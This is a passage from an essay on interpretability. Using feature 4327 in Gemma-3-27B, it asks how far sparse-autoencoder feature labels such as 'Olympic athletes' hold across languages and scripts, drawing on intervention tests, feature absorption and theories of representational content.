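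The fourth step requires damage specific to the information being tested. Suppose a model gives "is" a probability of 99 percent and "are" 1 percent after "the man with the children". If an intervention changes these to 50 percent each, the model was probably using information about whether the subject is singular. If the intervention instead produces 99 percent for "was" and 1 percent for "were", the output may be worse, but the model has kept that information.

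A "modify" intervention moves every probe's answer towards a distribution q that the researcher chooses, and again leaves other properties alone. The condition is

D(q ‖ g(a(h(s)))) < D(q ‖ g(h(s)))

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. A "correct" intervention is a modification in which q is the truth. If it improves the output in the expected way, the original activity misrepresented the property. Harding's example is a model that wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" ungrammatical, perhaps because it treats "waltzes" as a verb. Researchers would move the probes towards "noun" and see whether the model becomes more likely to accept the sentence.

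Harding also suggests how to find such a vector. Starting from the original vector h₀, researchers repeatedly take a small step that reduces

L(q, g(h)) + Σ λ_Y L(g_Y(h₀), g_Y(h))

The first term is the cross-entropy between the probe's answer and the target q. The sum penalizes changes in the answers of probes for other properties Y, and λ_Y sets the weight for each property.

Harding distinguishes misrepresenting a property from not representing it, so this framework can also test which of the two happens when feature 4327 stays inactive on a Cyrillic sentence. Suppose researchers train probes on equal numbers of texts with and without Olympic athletes. If the probes give the Cyrillic sentence about a 50 percent chance of mentioning Olympic athletes, the model's activity carries no information either way. If they give it 5 percent, and correcting the activity improves the output, the activity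 misrepresents the sentence as being about something else. Either result would apply to the whole activation vector, not to feature 4327 alone.

### Switching feature 4327 on and off

For a single feature there is a simpler intervention, because the decoder already provides a direction d. Researchers can add some amount k of it to the activation vector x:

x′ = x + k d

To activate feature 4327 in a Cyrillic sentence on which it was silent, they would set k to the feature's activation on the English version. To remove it from a sentence on which it fired with activation f, they would set k to −f. They would then run the remaining layers and measure how much the probability of a relevant word w changes:

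Δ = log p′(w) − log p(w)

The word w could be "medal" in English and медаља in Serbian Cyrillic. If the intervention raises the probability of "medal" from 2 to 6 percent in an English text and that of медаља from 1 to 3 percent in a Cyrillic one, both probabilities triple and Δ is about 1.1 for both. The feature should be inactive on the English text too, because adding its direction where it is already active may have little effect. Researchers also need the probability of the whole word, because медаља may consist of several tokens.

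A Serbian report on Novak Djokovic's gold medal in Paris in 2024 would be a better test than the sentence about Maciej Krezel, because a Paralympian may not count as an Olympic athlete. Karne's example of feature 4430, in the same layer, is also suitable. The feature did not activate on the Cyrillic version of a sentence about four-month-old mice that used to be diabetic. Claude Sonnet labelled it "mice", and Gemini labelled it "animals in studies". Activating it in Cyrillic would test whether it works there, and might also show which label is better. If it promotes the Serbian words for rats and rabbits as strongly as the word for mice, that favours Gemini's label.

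The table shows how to interpret the main possible results for feature 4327.

| Activating it in Serbian Cyrillic | Removing it in Serbian Cyrillic | Best interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Promotes Serbian words about the topic | Makes predictions worse, as in English | The content is "Olympic athletes", and the silence is a failure in earlier layers |
| Promotes Serbian words about the topic | Changes little | The content is "Olympic athletes", but other features supply the same information |
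| Promotes only English words | Changes little or improves predictions | The content is "Olympic athletes, in English" |
| Changes little | Changes little | The later layers don't use the feature in Serbian Cyrillic |

The last result would support the exception for Serbian Cyrillic only if the feature still had its usual effects in Russian and Serbian Latin. If it had those effects only in English, the content "in English" would be more plausible.

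Researchers should first try the tests on features for which they already know the correct result. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) describes a feature near the start of Llama 3.2 1B, a small model, whose label refers to common Bulgarian suffixes. Its effects should be largely confined to Bulgarian and closely related languages. If the tests gave the same result for this feature as for one that represents a topic in every language, they would not help researchers decide what feature 4327 represents.

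### Interventions across languages

Karne did not intervene on feature 4327, but other researchers have run similar experiments. In a 2025 study, Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They suppressed a group of features for opposites and activated a group for synonyms that they had found with an English prompt. The model then gave a synonym of "small" in the language of each prompt. When they instead replaced the features for small size with features for heat, also from an English prompt, the model gave the opposite of "hot" in each language. Replacing the features that detect the prompt's language changed the language of the answer but not its meaning.

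The first row of the table predicts this pattern for a shared concept. A feature for heat that promoted only English words would not have made the model answer correctly in Chinese. But the experiment used common adjectives in three widely used languages, and it changed features in groups. A feature can also be active in several languages without mattering equally in each. Of the 27 features in the multilingual groups, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 were important influences on the answer in all three.

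In the patching experiments described earlier, Dumas and colleagues used 200 pairs of translation prompts in Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, numbered from 0. The copied activity began to change the language of the answer at layer 12 and the concept at about layer 17.

Averaging a word's activity over several input languages gave an improvement, but averaging over different prompts in the same pair of languages did not. The benefit therefore came from combining languages and not just from averaging out noise. The same improvement appeared in five other models, including Llama 2 70B and Aya 23 8B, which its developers trained specifically to be multilingual.

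They also inserted the averaged activity into a prompt that asked for a definition. The model's definitions were about as close to dictionary definitions as those it wrote when given the word itself, or slightly closer. This is good evidence about use, because the later layers could apply the same activity to two different tasks. However, the concepts were simple, and many came from a list of 200 words for things that are easy to picture, whereas Olympic athletes are a more specialized subject. A whole activation vector also contains much more than one feature, so the experiments show that a shared concept exists but not which features carry it.

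Schut and colleagues computed steering directions from English text, and the directions also worked on output in other languages. This is further evidence that later layers can use a concept across languages, though they may use it more effectively in some languages than in others.

### Why the tests could mislead

An effect that appears only in English could come from the model's last layers rather than the feature's content. Lindsey and colleagues found that in Claude 3.5 Haiku, features in the middle layers were often shared across languages, while those near the beginning and end were mostly specific to one language. Feature 4327 might therefore lead the middle layers to represent a Cyrillic text as being about athletes, but the last layers might not turn this into Serbian words. In Haiku, shared features for "large" also had stronger direct effects on the English word than on its equivalents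 in other languages, so we should expect somewhat weaker effects in Serbian even for a concept the model shares across languages.

Harding suggests using the logit lens to see how an intervention changes the prediction at each later layer. But Bayazit and colleagues found that the logit lens tends to favour English, so it may be better to choose an output that requires no Serbian words. Researchers could follow the Cyrillic text with a question about its topic and have the model answer A or B. This would also help show whether the feature represents the topic or only prompts the model to write about athletes.

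A forced activation may also be unlike any that occurs naturally. To change Haiku's answers, Lindsey and colleagues had to set the synonym features to about four times their normal activation. Karne found that the median active feature at layer 31 of Gemma-3-27B had an activation of 518 and that only 5 percent exceeded 1,832, so four times the median, about 2,070, would be in the top 5 percent. If feature 4327 promoted медаља only at such a level, this would show what the later layers can do with an extreme input, but on Millikan's view content depends on what they normally do. Researchers should therefore keep the forced activation within the range the feature reaches on ordinary text.

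A normal activation of feature 4327 can still be unnatural if related features don't fire with it. They usually do when it fires on an English text, and the later layers may need the combination. One solution is to copy the whole activation vector from the Serbian Latin version of the sentence, on which feature 4327 did fire. The two versions have the same words and meaning, so this changes much less than copying from English would. However, Harding warns that copying activity from another input proves little unless we already know that the activity represents that input correctly. Copying the whole vector also replaces every other feature that differs between the scripts, so an effect might not be due to feature 4327.

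Removing a feature can instead understate its role, because other parts of the model can make up for the loss. Even if removing feature 4327 from a Cyrillic sentence does no damage, the later layers may still have used it. Switching Qian and Scherrer's language features, for example, barely changed the output language. A large effect from a single feature is therefore much more informative than no effect.

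The disjunction problem also arises for effects. Suppose activating feature 4327 promotes "medal" in English, "medalja" in Serbian Latin and "медаља" in Serbian Cyrillic. We could call this one effect, the promotion of words about Olympic athletes, or list three effects, one for each form. The list would fit a content such as "Olympic athletes, in English or Serbian". Looking at a feature's effects instead of its causes doesn't by itself tell us which description is right.

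Researchers could test the general description against the list by trying the intervention in Macedonian, which they hadn't used before. If the feature promotes the Macedonian word for "medal", the general description predicted this, but the list needs another item. Shea similarly requires information to hold for a single reason and not by coincidence, and Harding treats success on new inputs as the sign that it does. Researchers could also look for a single connection in the later layers that produces the effect in every language. If disabling it removed all the effects, the general description would correspond to something in the model.

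Harding allows that if no intervention can change one property without changing another, there may be no fact about which of them the activity represents. Bergman argues that this indeterminacy isn't a serious problem for a theory of content. The word "bald" has a meaning although there is no exact number of hairs at which it stops applying, and the frog's state may likewise be indeterminate between "food" and "small, dark, moving thing". Feature 4327 could be indeterminate between "Olympic athletes" and "competing at the Olympics" if the later layers respond the same way to both. Its content could still clearly cover texts in Serbian Cyrillic.

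## Whether one feature or several carry the concept

Each theory so far assumes that feature 4327 is the vehicle and offers a way to determine its content. But the feature is one of 16,384 in a dictionary, and another dictionary would divide the same activity differently. When the feature doesn't fire on a Serbian Cyrillic sentence, the model might still represent the Olympic athlete through other features, or along a direction that matches no single feature.

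### How a general feature gets gaps

When researchers train a larger dictionary for the same model, a general feature often splits into more specific ones, which is called feature splitting. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation feature that splits into features for commas, periods and question marks, with none left for punctuation in general.

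Feature absorption is harder to notice because the general feature stays in the dictionary and still seems to match its label. But in some cases that the label covers, a more specific feature fires instead.

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) used a spelling task to identify the problem. They asked Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, for the first letters of words, and trained a linear classifier for each letter on the model's activity at the word. In layer 3, feature 6510 seemed to detect words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. But it didn't fire on "short", although the classifier detected the S and the model could spell the word. Feature 1085, which responds to variants of the word "short", fired instead.

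Feature 1085 supplied the missing information. Its direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the classifier's direction, about a fifth that of feature 6510. But its activation on "short" was about five times as large as feature 6510's usual activation, so the two features contribute about equally to "starts with S". Switching off feature 1085 had by far the largest effect on the model's answer. After Chanin and colleagues removed the part of feature 1085 that lies along the classifier's direction, switching off the rest had no significant effect.

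The penalty on active features explains why this happens. If s is the direction for "starts with S" and w is the direction for the word "short", the activity on "short" is roughly s + w. A dictionary with one feature for each direction reconstructs this activity only when both features fire, which incurs a penalty of 2λ. If the "short" feature instead has the direction s + w, it reconstructs the activity alone, with a penalty of λ. The total penalty is therefore lower if the general "starts with S" feature doesn't fire on "short".

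Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation with four known features. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When one feature occurred only with a more common one, the entry for the common feature stopped firing exactly when both occurred. They also found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in wider and sparser dictionaries.

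Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derived a more general result for an idealized dictionary. If one feature fires only when another does, an optimal dictionary can't contain both. A "labrador" feature would fire only when a "dog" feature does, so the "dog" feature must either split into breeds or fire only on dogs that have no feature of their own. Widening the dictionary doesn't end the splitting. In the extreme case, one optimal solution gives every data point its own feature, so we can't expect a large enough dictionary to recover the model's real concepts.

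Researchers have proposed several remedies for splitting and absorption. *C²R* (2026) traces both problems to the practice of penalizing active features one sample at a time. Adding a term for consistency across samples reduced both without worsening reconstruction. *Tree SAE* (2026) builds a hierarchy into the dictionary. A tree normally gives each entry one parent, which suits a feature for labradors better than one for Olympic athletes in Serbian Cyrillic, which belongs under both a topic and a language. *When Trees Are Not Enough* (2026) uses more flexible graphs instead. Researchers still usually test such remedies on the first-letter task, which doesn't show whether a feature for a topic works in a second alphabet.

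### How training could produce a gap in Cyrillic

Absorption could explain the Cyrillic misses if the dictionary had a feature for, say, Olympic reports in Serbian Cyrillic. That feature's direction could include the general direction for Olympic athletes, so feature 4327 would not need to fire. But the added feature would reduce the penalty only on this very rare kind of text, so a dictionary of 16,384 entries will probably contain a more common feature instead. The explanation is more plausible for a dictionary with a million entries.

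The penalty can also produce a gap without any specific feature. Let a be the strength of the model's activity along feature 4327's direction, and suppose this direction is at right angles to those of the other active features. If the feature fires with activation a, it costs λ. If it doesn't fire, the squared error rises by a². In an optimal dictionary, the feature therefore fires only if

a² > λ

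Suppose λ is 100,000, and a is 400 for the English sentence and 300 for the Cyrillic one. The squares are 160,000 and 90,000, so the feature fires in English but not in Cyrillic, although the Cyrillic activity is three-quarters as strong. The Cyrillic activity goes into the reconstruction error instead. Later layers still receive it, because their input is the model's own activity, not the reconstruction.

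This could also happen if a broader feature fires instead, as Karne suggests. If a feature for athletes accounts for most of the activity on the sentence about Krezel, the remainder may be too small to outweigh the penalty for activating feature 4327.

A dictionary may also fit rare text badly. Dorrell took a GPT-2 dictionary trained on English web text and checked 3,700 of its features for pairs that break the optimality condition. Dorrell found none on English web text, but some on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. For example, a feature for French loan words fired widely on French text, and one that responds to islands and beaches in English fired inside nested indentation in code. The language model was the same throughout, so a feature can respond to very different things when the text differs from what its dictionary was trained on. Researchers could run the same check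 on Gemma's dictionaries with Serbian Cyrillic text.

### Finding what fires instead

To find out whether the concept is missing or only feature 4327 is silent, researchers could run what we can call a replacement test:

1. Train a linear classifier to detect Olympic athletes from the model's raw activity at layer 40, using only English and Russian texts, and test it on Serbian Cyrillic. The comparison texts should include other sports reports, so that the classifier can't succeed by detecting sport.
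2. For each Cyrillic text that feature 4327 misses, calculate how much every active feature adds along the classifier's direction p. With p scaled to length 1, feature i adds fᵢ(dᵢ · p).
3. Remove this contribution from the feature that adds the most, and see whether the model's answers about the text get worse.
4. Repeat the test with dictionaries of other widths.

The table shows the main possible results.

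| Which classifier detects the athlete in Cyrillic | What fires on the Cyrillic text | Best interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| The one trained on English and Russian | A specific feature that adds along the classifier's direction | Another feature has absorbed these cases |
| The one trained on English and Russian | No feature that adds much along this direction | The dictionary leaves the concept in its reconstruction error |
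| Only one trained on Serbian Cyrillic | Features specific to Serbian | The model has a separate vehicle for this rendering |
| Neither | A feature for athletes or sport | The model carries only a broader concept here |

The third step may not work at layer 40 of 62. Chanin and colleagues could not measure absorption beyond layer 17 of 26 in Gemma-2-2B, which is about the same relative depth. By then the model had copied the letter to the final token, so changing the original word had little effect. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for autoencoders, therefore measures absorption from contributions along the classifier's direction, as in the second step. This works at any depth, but it doesn't show that the model uses those contributions.

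Several features may represent one concept together. Chanin and colleagues add features to a classifier one at a time, and count each addition as part of a split if it raises the F1 score by more than 0.03. Whether a Cyrillic feature passes this threshold depends on the mix of texts. For example, one feature might have the average miss rates for layer 40 and no false alarms, and a second might catch every Cyrillic text the first misses. If the four renderings are equally common, adding the second feature raises F1 from 0.90 to 0.94, so it counts. If they are as common as on the web, F1 rises by about 0.0002, so it doesn't.

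Comparing dictionaries of different widths helps separate the explanations. If absorption causes the gap, the gap should usually grow as the dictionary gets wider. If the model's own activity is weaker in Cyrillic, the classifier, which doesn't depend on any dictionary, should show this too. Karne reports that the overlap between sets of features held up across widths, but doesn't report the same check for the labels.

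### Groups chosen to fit a concept

We can too easily find a group of features that covers every rendering. Suppose feature 4327 misses ten Cyrillic sentences. About 20 features are active on each of them, so we can pick one feature from each and say that the concept's vehicle is "feature 4327 or any of these ten". This group has no misses on the sample, and if we pick only features that don't fire on the comparison texts, it adds no false alarms either.

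The disjunction problem now arises again for the vehicle. We keep the content fixed and add features to the vehicle until the two match, rather than adding causes to the content. The same method would produce a group of features for any content, including "Olympic athletes, except in Serbian Cyrillic".

A linear direction can have the same problem. A linear classifier has an adjustable weight for each of the several thousand numbers in the activation vector. With only 300 sentences, it can almost always find a direction that separates two groups perfectly, even if the sentences were assigned to the groups at random. Researchers should therefore choose the group of features or the direction on some texts and test it on others, preferably including a rendering they haven't used, such as Bulgarian.

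They could also check whether later layers treat a group's features alike. Features 6510 and 1085 pass this test in the spelling task, because both add to the same direction and the model's answer depends on what they add. This is a good reason to regard the shared direction, rather than the list of two features, as the vehicle for "starts with S". We would have no such reason if we had grouped ten features only because we needed them to cover ten sentences.

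### Neurons as the unit

Researchers could also look for the vehicle among the model's neurons, of which each layer has thousands. A neuron computes one number and adds a fixed vector, multiplied by that number, to the activation vector. Unlike a dictionary entry, a neuron is part of the model and gets its weights from the model's own training. Many researchers switched to autoencoders because neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. The most famous example, a neuron in an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

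In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that most neurons are understandable after all. Cammarata retrained versions of the image model across a 300-fold range of sizes, followed neurons as they developed, and examined samples of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B. The essay treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate cases. By this count, about 90 percent of cases have one main function, another 7 percent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood.

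*Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Cammarata now thinks the "cat or car" neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share. If so, the neuron has a single content, which "cat or car" describes poorly. Another neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The strings that activate it look like an arbitrary list unless we know how it developed.

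Cammarata notes that the percentages depend on whether, for example, closely related idioms in two languages count as one thing, and considers this unimportant. But it is the central issue for the Serbian results, because a neuron that responds to reports about athletes in English and Serbian responds to one thing if we count by meaning and two if we count by wording.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical companion to the essay, sorts a neuron's activity by the computations it takes part in. Most neurons in the model studied had a single function, or one that mattered far more than the rest. Given a short description of a neuron, a language model could tell with 95 percent accuracy which texts would activate it. But the alternatives were random texts, which seldom include close competitors such as a report about a chess champion, so the test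 was a poor check on whether a description was slightly too broad or too narrow.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examine both what makes neurons fire and what they contribute to the output. They read each neuron's output vector with the J-lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe in *Circuits Updates* as a way to read out the concepts in a model's intermediate layers. The J-lens estimates how small changes in activity affect the output, averaged over many token positions. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less. They also switched neurons off and moved their outputs to other layers. A neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning in most layers. Many neurons contributed to a fact, but they mostly concerned related concepts.

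One of their examples is a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B that promotes "John" when the answer is John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords, or the John credited with writing the fourth Gospel. Its automatic description, written from the texts that activate it, doesn't mention John. Judging by what activates it, the neuron looks like a detector for "password tools or Gospels", but its effect is to promote a single word. Serbian text could help to decide what the neuron represents, because the author of the Gospel is Јован in Serbian, while the English name John is usually written Џон. If the neuron promoted neither word in Serbian text, it would seem to represent the English word "John".

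These findings suggest that labeling an autoencoder feature only by what activates it can make a unified feature look disjunctive. Researchers could also select neurons that respond to Olympic athletes in English and Russian and measure how often those neurons fail to respond to them in Serbian Cyrillic. If the neurons fail as often as dictionary features do, the dictionary is probably not the cause. Neurons have no learned threshold, so researchers would have to decide how much activity counts as a response.

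It is unclear whether neurons are a better unit than features. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by the anonymous author inneratom-ai (2026), measures how many neurons 23 open models need at each token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. Larger models need more neurons but a smaller share of their total. The largest Gemma 3 model, which contains feature 4327, needs 21.5 percent of its neurons, about 20 times as many neurons as the smallest Gemma 3 model needs, so one neuron may contribute little to the representation of an athlete. In *Part 2* of their study, Shone and Dunlap found that neurons usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Chanin and colleagues found a similar shortfall for autoencoder features in the spelling task. A concept may often lie along a direction that no single neuron or feature matches, so it is safer to compare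 several units than to assume that either kind carries the concept.

### Content from a pattern of relations

Structural accounts of representation hold that it is a mistake to look for one vehicle at a time. A map represents a city because the distances between its marks match the distances between the city's buildings, and a single mark removed from the map represents nothing in particular. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, applies this idea to language models. A structural correspondence pairs internal states with things in the world so that relations among the states preserve relations among the things. The two sets of relations can differ in kind. In a rat's brain, for example, cells that respond to neighbouring places tend to be active together, so which cells are active together corresponds to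 which places are close together.

Researchers have found such correspondences in language models. In one study that Williams discusses, words for similar colours produced similar activity, and the whole pattern had a modest but statistically significant resemblance to the arrangement of colours in human perception. In another, activity along certain directions matched the order of events.

Williams argues that this isn't yet representation, because with enough freedom in pairing states with things, almost any structure matches almost any other. A match can also be a by-product. If a model's activity reflects how people use colour words, and people's use of the words reflects the colours, the activity will match the colours even if the model uses only the match with the words. A correspondence fixes content only if the system exploits it, so that the match helps explain why the system succeeds.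 Rats meet this condition if they use the pattern in their place cells to plan the shortest route.

For the Serbian case, researchers could take ten topics, such as Olympic athletes, Paralympians, chess champions, coaches and stadiums, and measure the distance between the model's activity for each pair, giving 45 distances. They would do this separately for English and Serbian Cyrillic texts and correlate the two lists. A high correlation would mean that Cyrillic reports about Olympic athletes have the same position relative to the other topics as English ones do, even if feature 4327 fires on only some of them. To test whether the model uses this structure, researchers could move the activity for a Cyrillic text from the position for athletes to the one for coaches and check whether the model's answers change to match.

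On the structural account, it matters much less if a single feature doesn't activate. The account also allows for errors. If the model places the report about Krezel among the chess champions, it misrepresents the report, just as a map is wrong if it shows a bridge in the wrong place. But the account still faces the disjunction problem, because if exchanging two topics leaves every distance the same, we can't tell from the distances which is which. The relations will also differ somewhat between languages, since Serbian sports reports mention different athletes and sports, and a structural theory needs a standard for how much difference is too much.

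### One content under two modes of presentation

Suppose the replacement test finds a second feature that fires only on Olympic athletes in Serbian Cyrillic. The two features might have different contents, one for each set of renderings, or they might refer to the same thing in different ways, as two names can. The ancient Greeks called a bright object in the evening sky Hesperus and one in the morning sky Phosphorus. Both are the planet Venus, but someone who didn't know this could believe that Hesperus was visible without believing that Phosphorus was. The philosopher Gottlob Frege explained this in 1892 by proposing that the two names refer to the same object but present it in different ways, which philosophers call modes of presentation.

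The two features could likewise both represent Olympic athletes, one as English, Russian and Serbian Latin texts present them and the other as Serbian Cyrillic texts do. If so, the fact that feature 4327 doesn't activate on Serbian Cyrillic would not be evidence that it represents something narrower. The conditions in which someone uses a name need not be part of what the name refers to. For example, when people used the name "Phosphorus" only in the morning, it still referred to the same planet, Venus, that is visible in the evening.

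Frege counted the mode of presentation as part of a name's meaning. On that view, the two features differ in meaning, but the same texts would make them correct, which is what matters for deciding whether a firing is an error.

Researchers could test for separate modes by checking whether information attached to one automatically reaches the other. For example, they could use English text to edit the model so that it assigns a swimmer to the wrong country, then ask about the swimmer's country in Serbian Cyrillic. If the model still gave its original answer, it would resemble someone who learns something about Hesperus and doesn't apply it to Phosphorus. Chalmers discusses experiments on "cheese" and "fromage" that suggest this kind of separation between English and French.

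This option doesn't by itself show that two features share a content. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" refer to the same planet because of facts about each name, and each feature likewise needs its own connection to Olympic athletes, through its causes, training or effects. A feature for all sport in Serbian Cyrillic wouldn't share that content, even if it fired on every sentence that feature 4327 missed, because firing on a report about a chess club's annual football match would be just as correct.

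## What a label should claim and which tests would decide

The label "Olympic athletes" could describe what makes feature 4327 fire, what the firing does, or what the feature represents. Each of these claims needs its own evidence, because one can be true when another is false. For example, the feature could fire on nearly every text about Olympic athletes without affecting the model's output, or it could respond to something that usually accompanies athletes.

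### Response, use and content

A response claim states which texts make a feature fire, in which renderings, and how often it fails. Karne's experiments support only a very modest one for feature 4327:

- Fired at the last token of the English, Russian and Serbian Latin versions of one sentence about a Paralympic skier, but not of the Serbian Cyrillic version. Miss and false-alarm rates unknown. Not tested in other languages.

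With more testing, the claim could look like this (all figures are invented):

- Fires at the last token of texts about Olympic athletes, including Paralympians. Misses 8 percent in English, 14 percent in Russian, 21 percent in Serbian Latin and 55 percent in Serbian Cyrillic, with 200 texts in each. Also fires on 30 percent of 200 English reports about chess champions. Not tested in other languages, in fiction, or in Serbian typed without its special letters.

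The claim should include the number of texts because a small sample gives only a rough estimate of a feature's miss rate. If a feature misses 5 of 20 texts, the 95 percent confidence interval for its miss rate runs from about 11 to 47 percent. If it misses 50 of 200, the interval is about 20 to 31 percent. The claim should also include the date, because labels can change. Karne notes that Neuronpedia can change its labels at any time and gives them no version number or time stamp, and therefore released saved copies of the labels used in the study.

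Karne suggests that labelling software could take its strongest examples from several languages, or flag features that respond inconsistently to equivalent texts. Both would improve claims about what a feature responds to, but a flag wouldn't show whether the label names the right concept.

A use claim states what a feature's activity does to later processing and to the output. The effects of feature 4327 are unknown, so this example is invented:

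- At its usual strength, triples the probability of "medal" in English texts and of its equivalents in Russian and Serbian Latin. Has almost no effect on медаља in Serbian Cyrillic. Not tested in other languages.

This is the claim that matters to someone who wants to steer a model, because a feature can detect a topic very well and still be useless for changing what the model writes about it.

A content claim states what the feature represents, and so which of its firings are mistakes. It needs a theory of content, which the label should name:

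- Represents Olympic athletes in any rendering, on a theory that bases content on what training favoured. Firing on a chess champion is an error. Silence on an athlete in Serbian Cyrillic is a failure to detect one.

Karne's experiments don't support this claim over the alternatives. Karne concludes that existing labels are best understood as claims about how features behave on the inputs they handle best. This makes them response claims with an unstated range.

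### Five hypotheses and five tests

There are at least five possible explanations for why feature 4327 does not activate on the Cyrillic sentence. Four have come up already. The feature may represent the whole concept but detect it unreliably, have a restricted content, share the concept with other features, or have no determinate content.

The feature may also respond to a surface pattern that accompanies the concept. The sentence about Krezel names a country, a sport and a person, as sports reports often do. A feature that responds to this combination would fire on most reports about Olympic athletes, but also on many about chess champions. Such a pattern need not involve the word on the label. Another of Karne's examples, feature 14448 at layer 40, is labelled "border" and fired on an English text about a bridge between a town in Brazil and one in French Guiana, though the text never uses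 the word "border". This feature may respond to borders, or merely to texts that name two neighbouring places.

The table shows what each hypothesis predicts for the tests described in earlier sections.

| Hypothesis | Response profile | Route-disabling | Continued training | Intervention | Replacement test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole concept, unreliably detected | Misses everywhere, more in rare renderings | Disabling one shared step silences the feature in every rendering | Cyrillic text without sport is enough to reduce misses | Promotes words about the topic in every rendering | A classifier trained on English and Russian detects the athlete, and no other feature stands in |
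| A restricted content | Almost never fires in the excluded rendering | The excluded rendering has no working route | Only Cyrillic reports about athletes help, or a different direction responds | Promotes such words only in the included renderings | Only a classifier trained on Cyrillic detects the athlete |
| A concept shared among several features | Misses cluster on texts where another feature fires | Disabling one shared step silences all of these features | Little change, because another feature covers the gap | The features have similar effects | Another feature adds along the classifier's direction |
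| A surface pattern that accompanies the concept | Misses and false alarms follow the pattern, in English too | Disabling the pattern's route silences the feature, and disabling the topic's route doesn't | The feature extends to the pattern in Cyrillic, whatever the topic | Promotes words that usually follow the pattern | The classifier detects the athlete, but feature 4327 adds little along its direction |
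| No determinate content | Several descriptions fit new texts equally well | The result depends on which step researchers disable | The result depends on the training text | The effects fit several descriptions | Several groups or directions do equally well |

Researchers could test for the surface pattern first, because they can do so in English. They would write reports about Olympic athletes that lack the pattern and reports about other people that have it. If the feature follows the pattern, its behaviour in Serbian is no longer evidence about the concept of an Olympic athlete.

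The response profile alone doesn't separate unreliable detection from a shared concept well, because the feature would miss some texts and catch others in either case. The replacement test separates them much better. Continued training and intervention are the most informative tests for separating unreliable detection from a restricted content, especially if the feature sometimes fires on Serbian Cyrillic.

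The last hypothesis is the hardest to establish because small samples and clumsy interventions also produce results that fit several descriptions. Researchers should accept it only after well-powered tests have failed to separate those descriptions. More than one hypothesis can be true at once. For example, one feature might respond to a surface pattern in English while another responds to the same pattern in Cyrillic.

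### A worked example

Suppose researchers find the invented response profile given above and then obtain the following results, which are also invented:

- **Route-disabling:** disabling one shared step silences the feature on Olympic athletes in all four renderings, but reports about chess champions still activate it.
- **Continued training:** training on Serbian Cyrillic text without sport reduces the Cyrillic miss rate from 55 to 24 percent.
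- **Intervention:** the effects match the invented use claim above, with almost none in Serbian Cyrillic. Nine of ten other topic features do promote suitable words there.
- **Replacement test:** a classifier trained on English and Russian detects the athlete in 85 percent of the Cyrillic texts that the feature misses, and no other feature adds much along its direction.

No row of the table matches all of these results. Continued training and the replacement test favour the reading that the feature represents the whole concept but detects it unreliably. The intervention favours a restricted content, and the chess reports are also consistent with a surface pattern. Of the readings in the table, only the shared concept looks unlikely.

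Under informational theories, the best label depends on the score used. With 200 texts of each kind, "Olympic athletes or chess champions" has the highest precision, at 1, compared with 0.91 for "Olympic athletes". "Olympic athletes, in English" has the highest recall, at 0.92. "Olympic athletes" has the highest F1 score, at 0.83, compared with 0.81 for the version that excludes Serbian Cyrillic and 0.80 for the one that adds chess champions.

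The chess reports still activate the feature when athletes don't, so their connection to it doesn't depend on the athletes' connection. Fodor's theory therefore assigns the feature no content, unless a defender accepts "Olympic athletes or chess champions" as the content.

A theory based on training favours the label "Olympic athletes" over the one that excludes Serbian Cyrillic, because the feature needed no Cyrillic examples of its own. The theory doesn't settle how to treat the feature's response to chess reports, because training without sport could not correct it. Researchers would have to measure whether training on chess reports weakens that response.

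On Millikan's theory, a feature's content depends on the needs of its consumers, which here are the later layers. They use feature 4327 successfully except in Serbian Cyrillic, a limitation most other topic features don't share, so the feature's content should exclude Serbian Cyrillic. The feature is then mistaken when it fires on a Cyrillic report about a swimmer at the Olympics, though it would be correct if training determined its content.

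The theories differ over which facts determine content, not over the miss rates or the effects, so more data of the same kind would not remove this disagreement. Researchers can therefore publish claims about what the feature responds to and how the model uses it, whichever theory is right.

### Whether there is always one right answer

The disagreement may exist because nothing in the model settles it. In *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, Egan (2018) argues that no one has found a natural relation that gives internal states determinate contents, and that scientists choose among candidate contents according to what they want to explain. They might describe the frog's state as representing a fly when explaining the frog's place in its environment, but as representing a "small, dark, moving thing" when explaining how its visual system works.

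Egan separates the mapping that groups physical states into vehicles from the mapping that assigns contents to those vehicles. An explanation of feature 4327 would include the formula for its score, its connections to later layers, and the kinds of text on which it is usually active. On Egan's view, these facts could fully explain how the model uses the feature. The label "Olympic athletes" would be a gloss, an informal description that connects the mechanism with something we already wanted to understand.

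This does not make every gloss acceptable. Egan points out that a system's states can't represent stock prices unless they track the market. Similarly, feature 4327 can't represent tax law if it has nothing to do with texts about tax. A state can also misrepresent. Once a theorist has assigned the content "fly" to the frog's state, it misrepresents anything else that sets it off. But Egan writes in her *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation* that such states are accurate or inaccurate only relative to a gloss. Two auditors with different aims could therefore disagree about whether feature 4327 misrepresented an input without either being wrong about the model.

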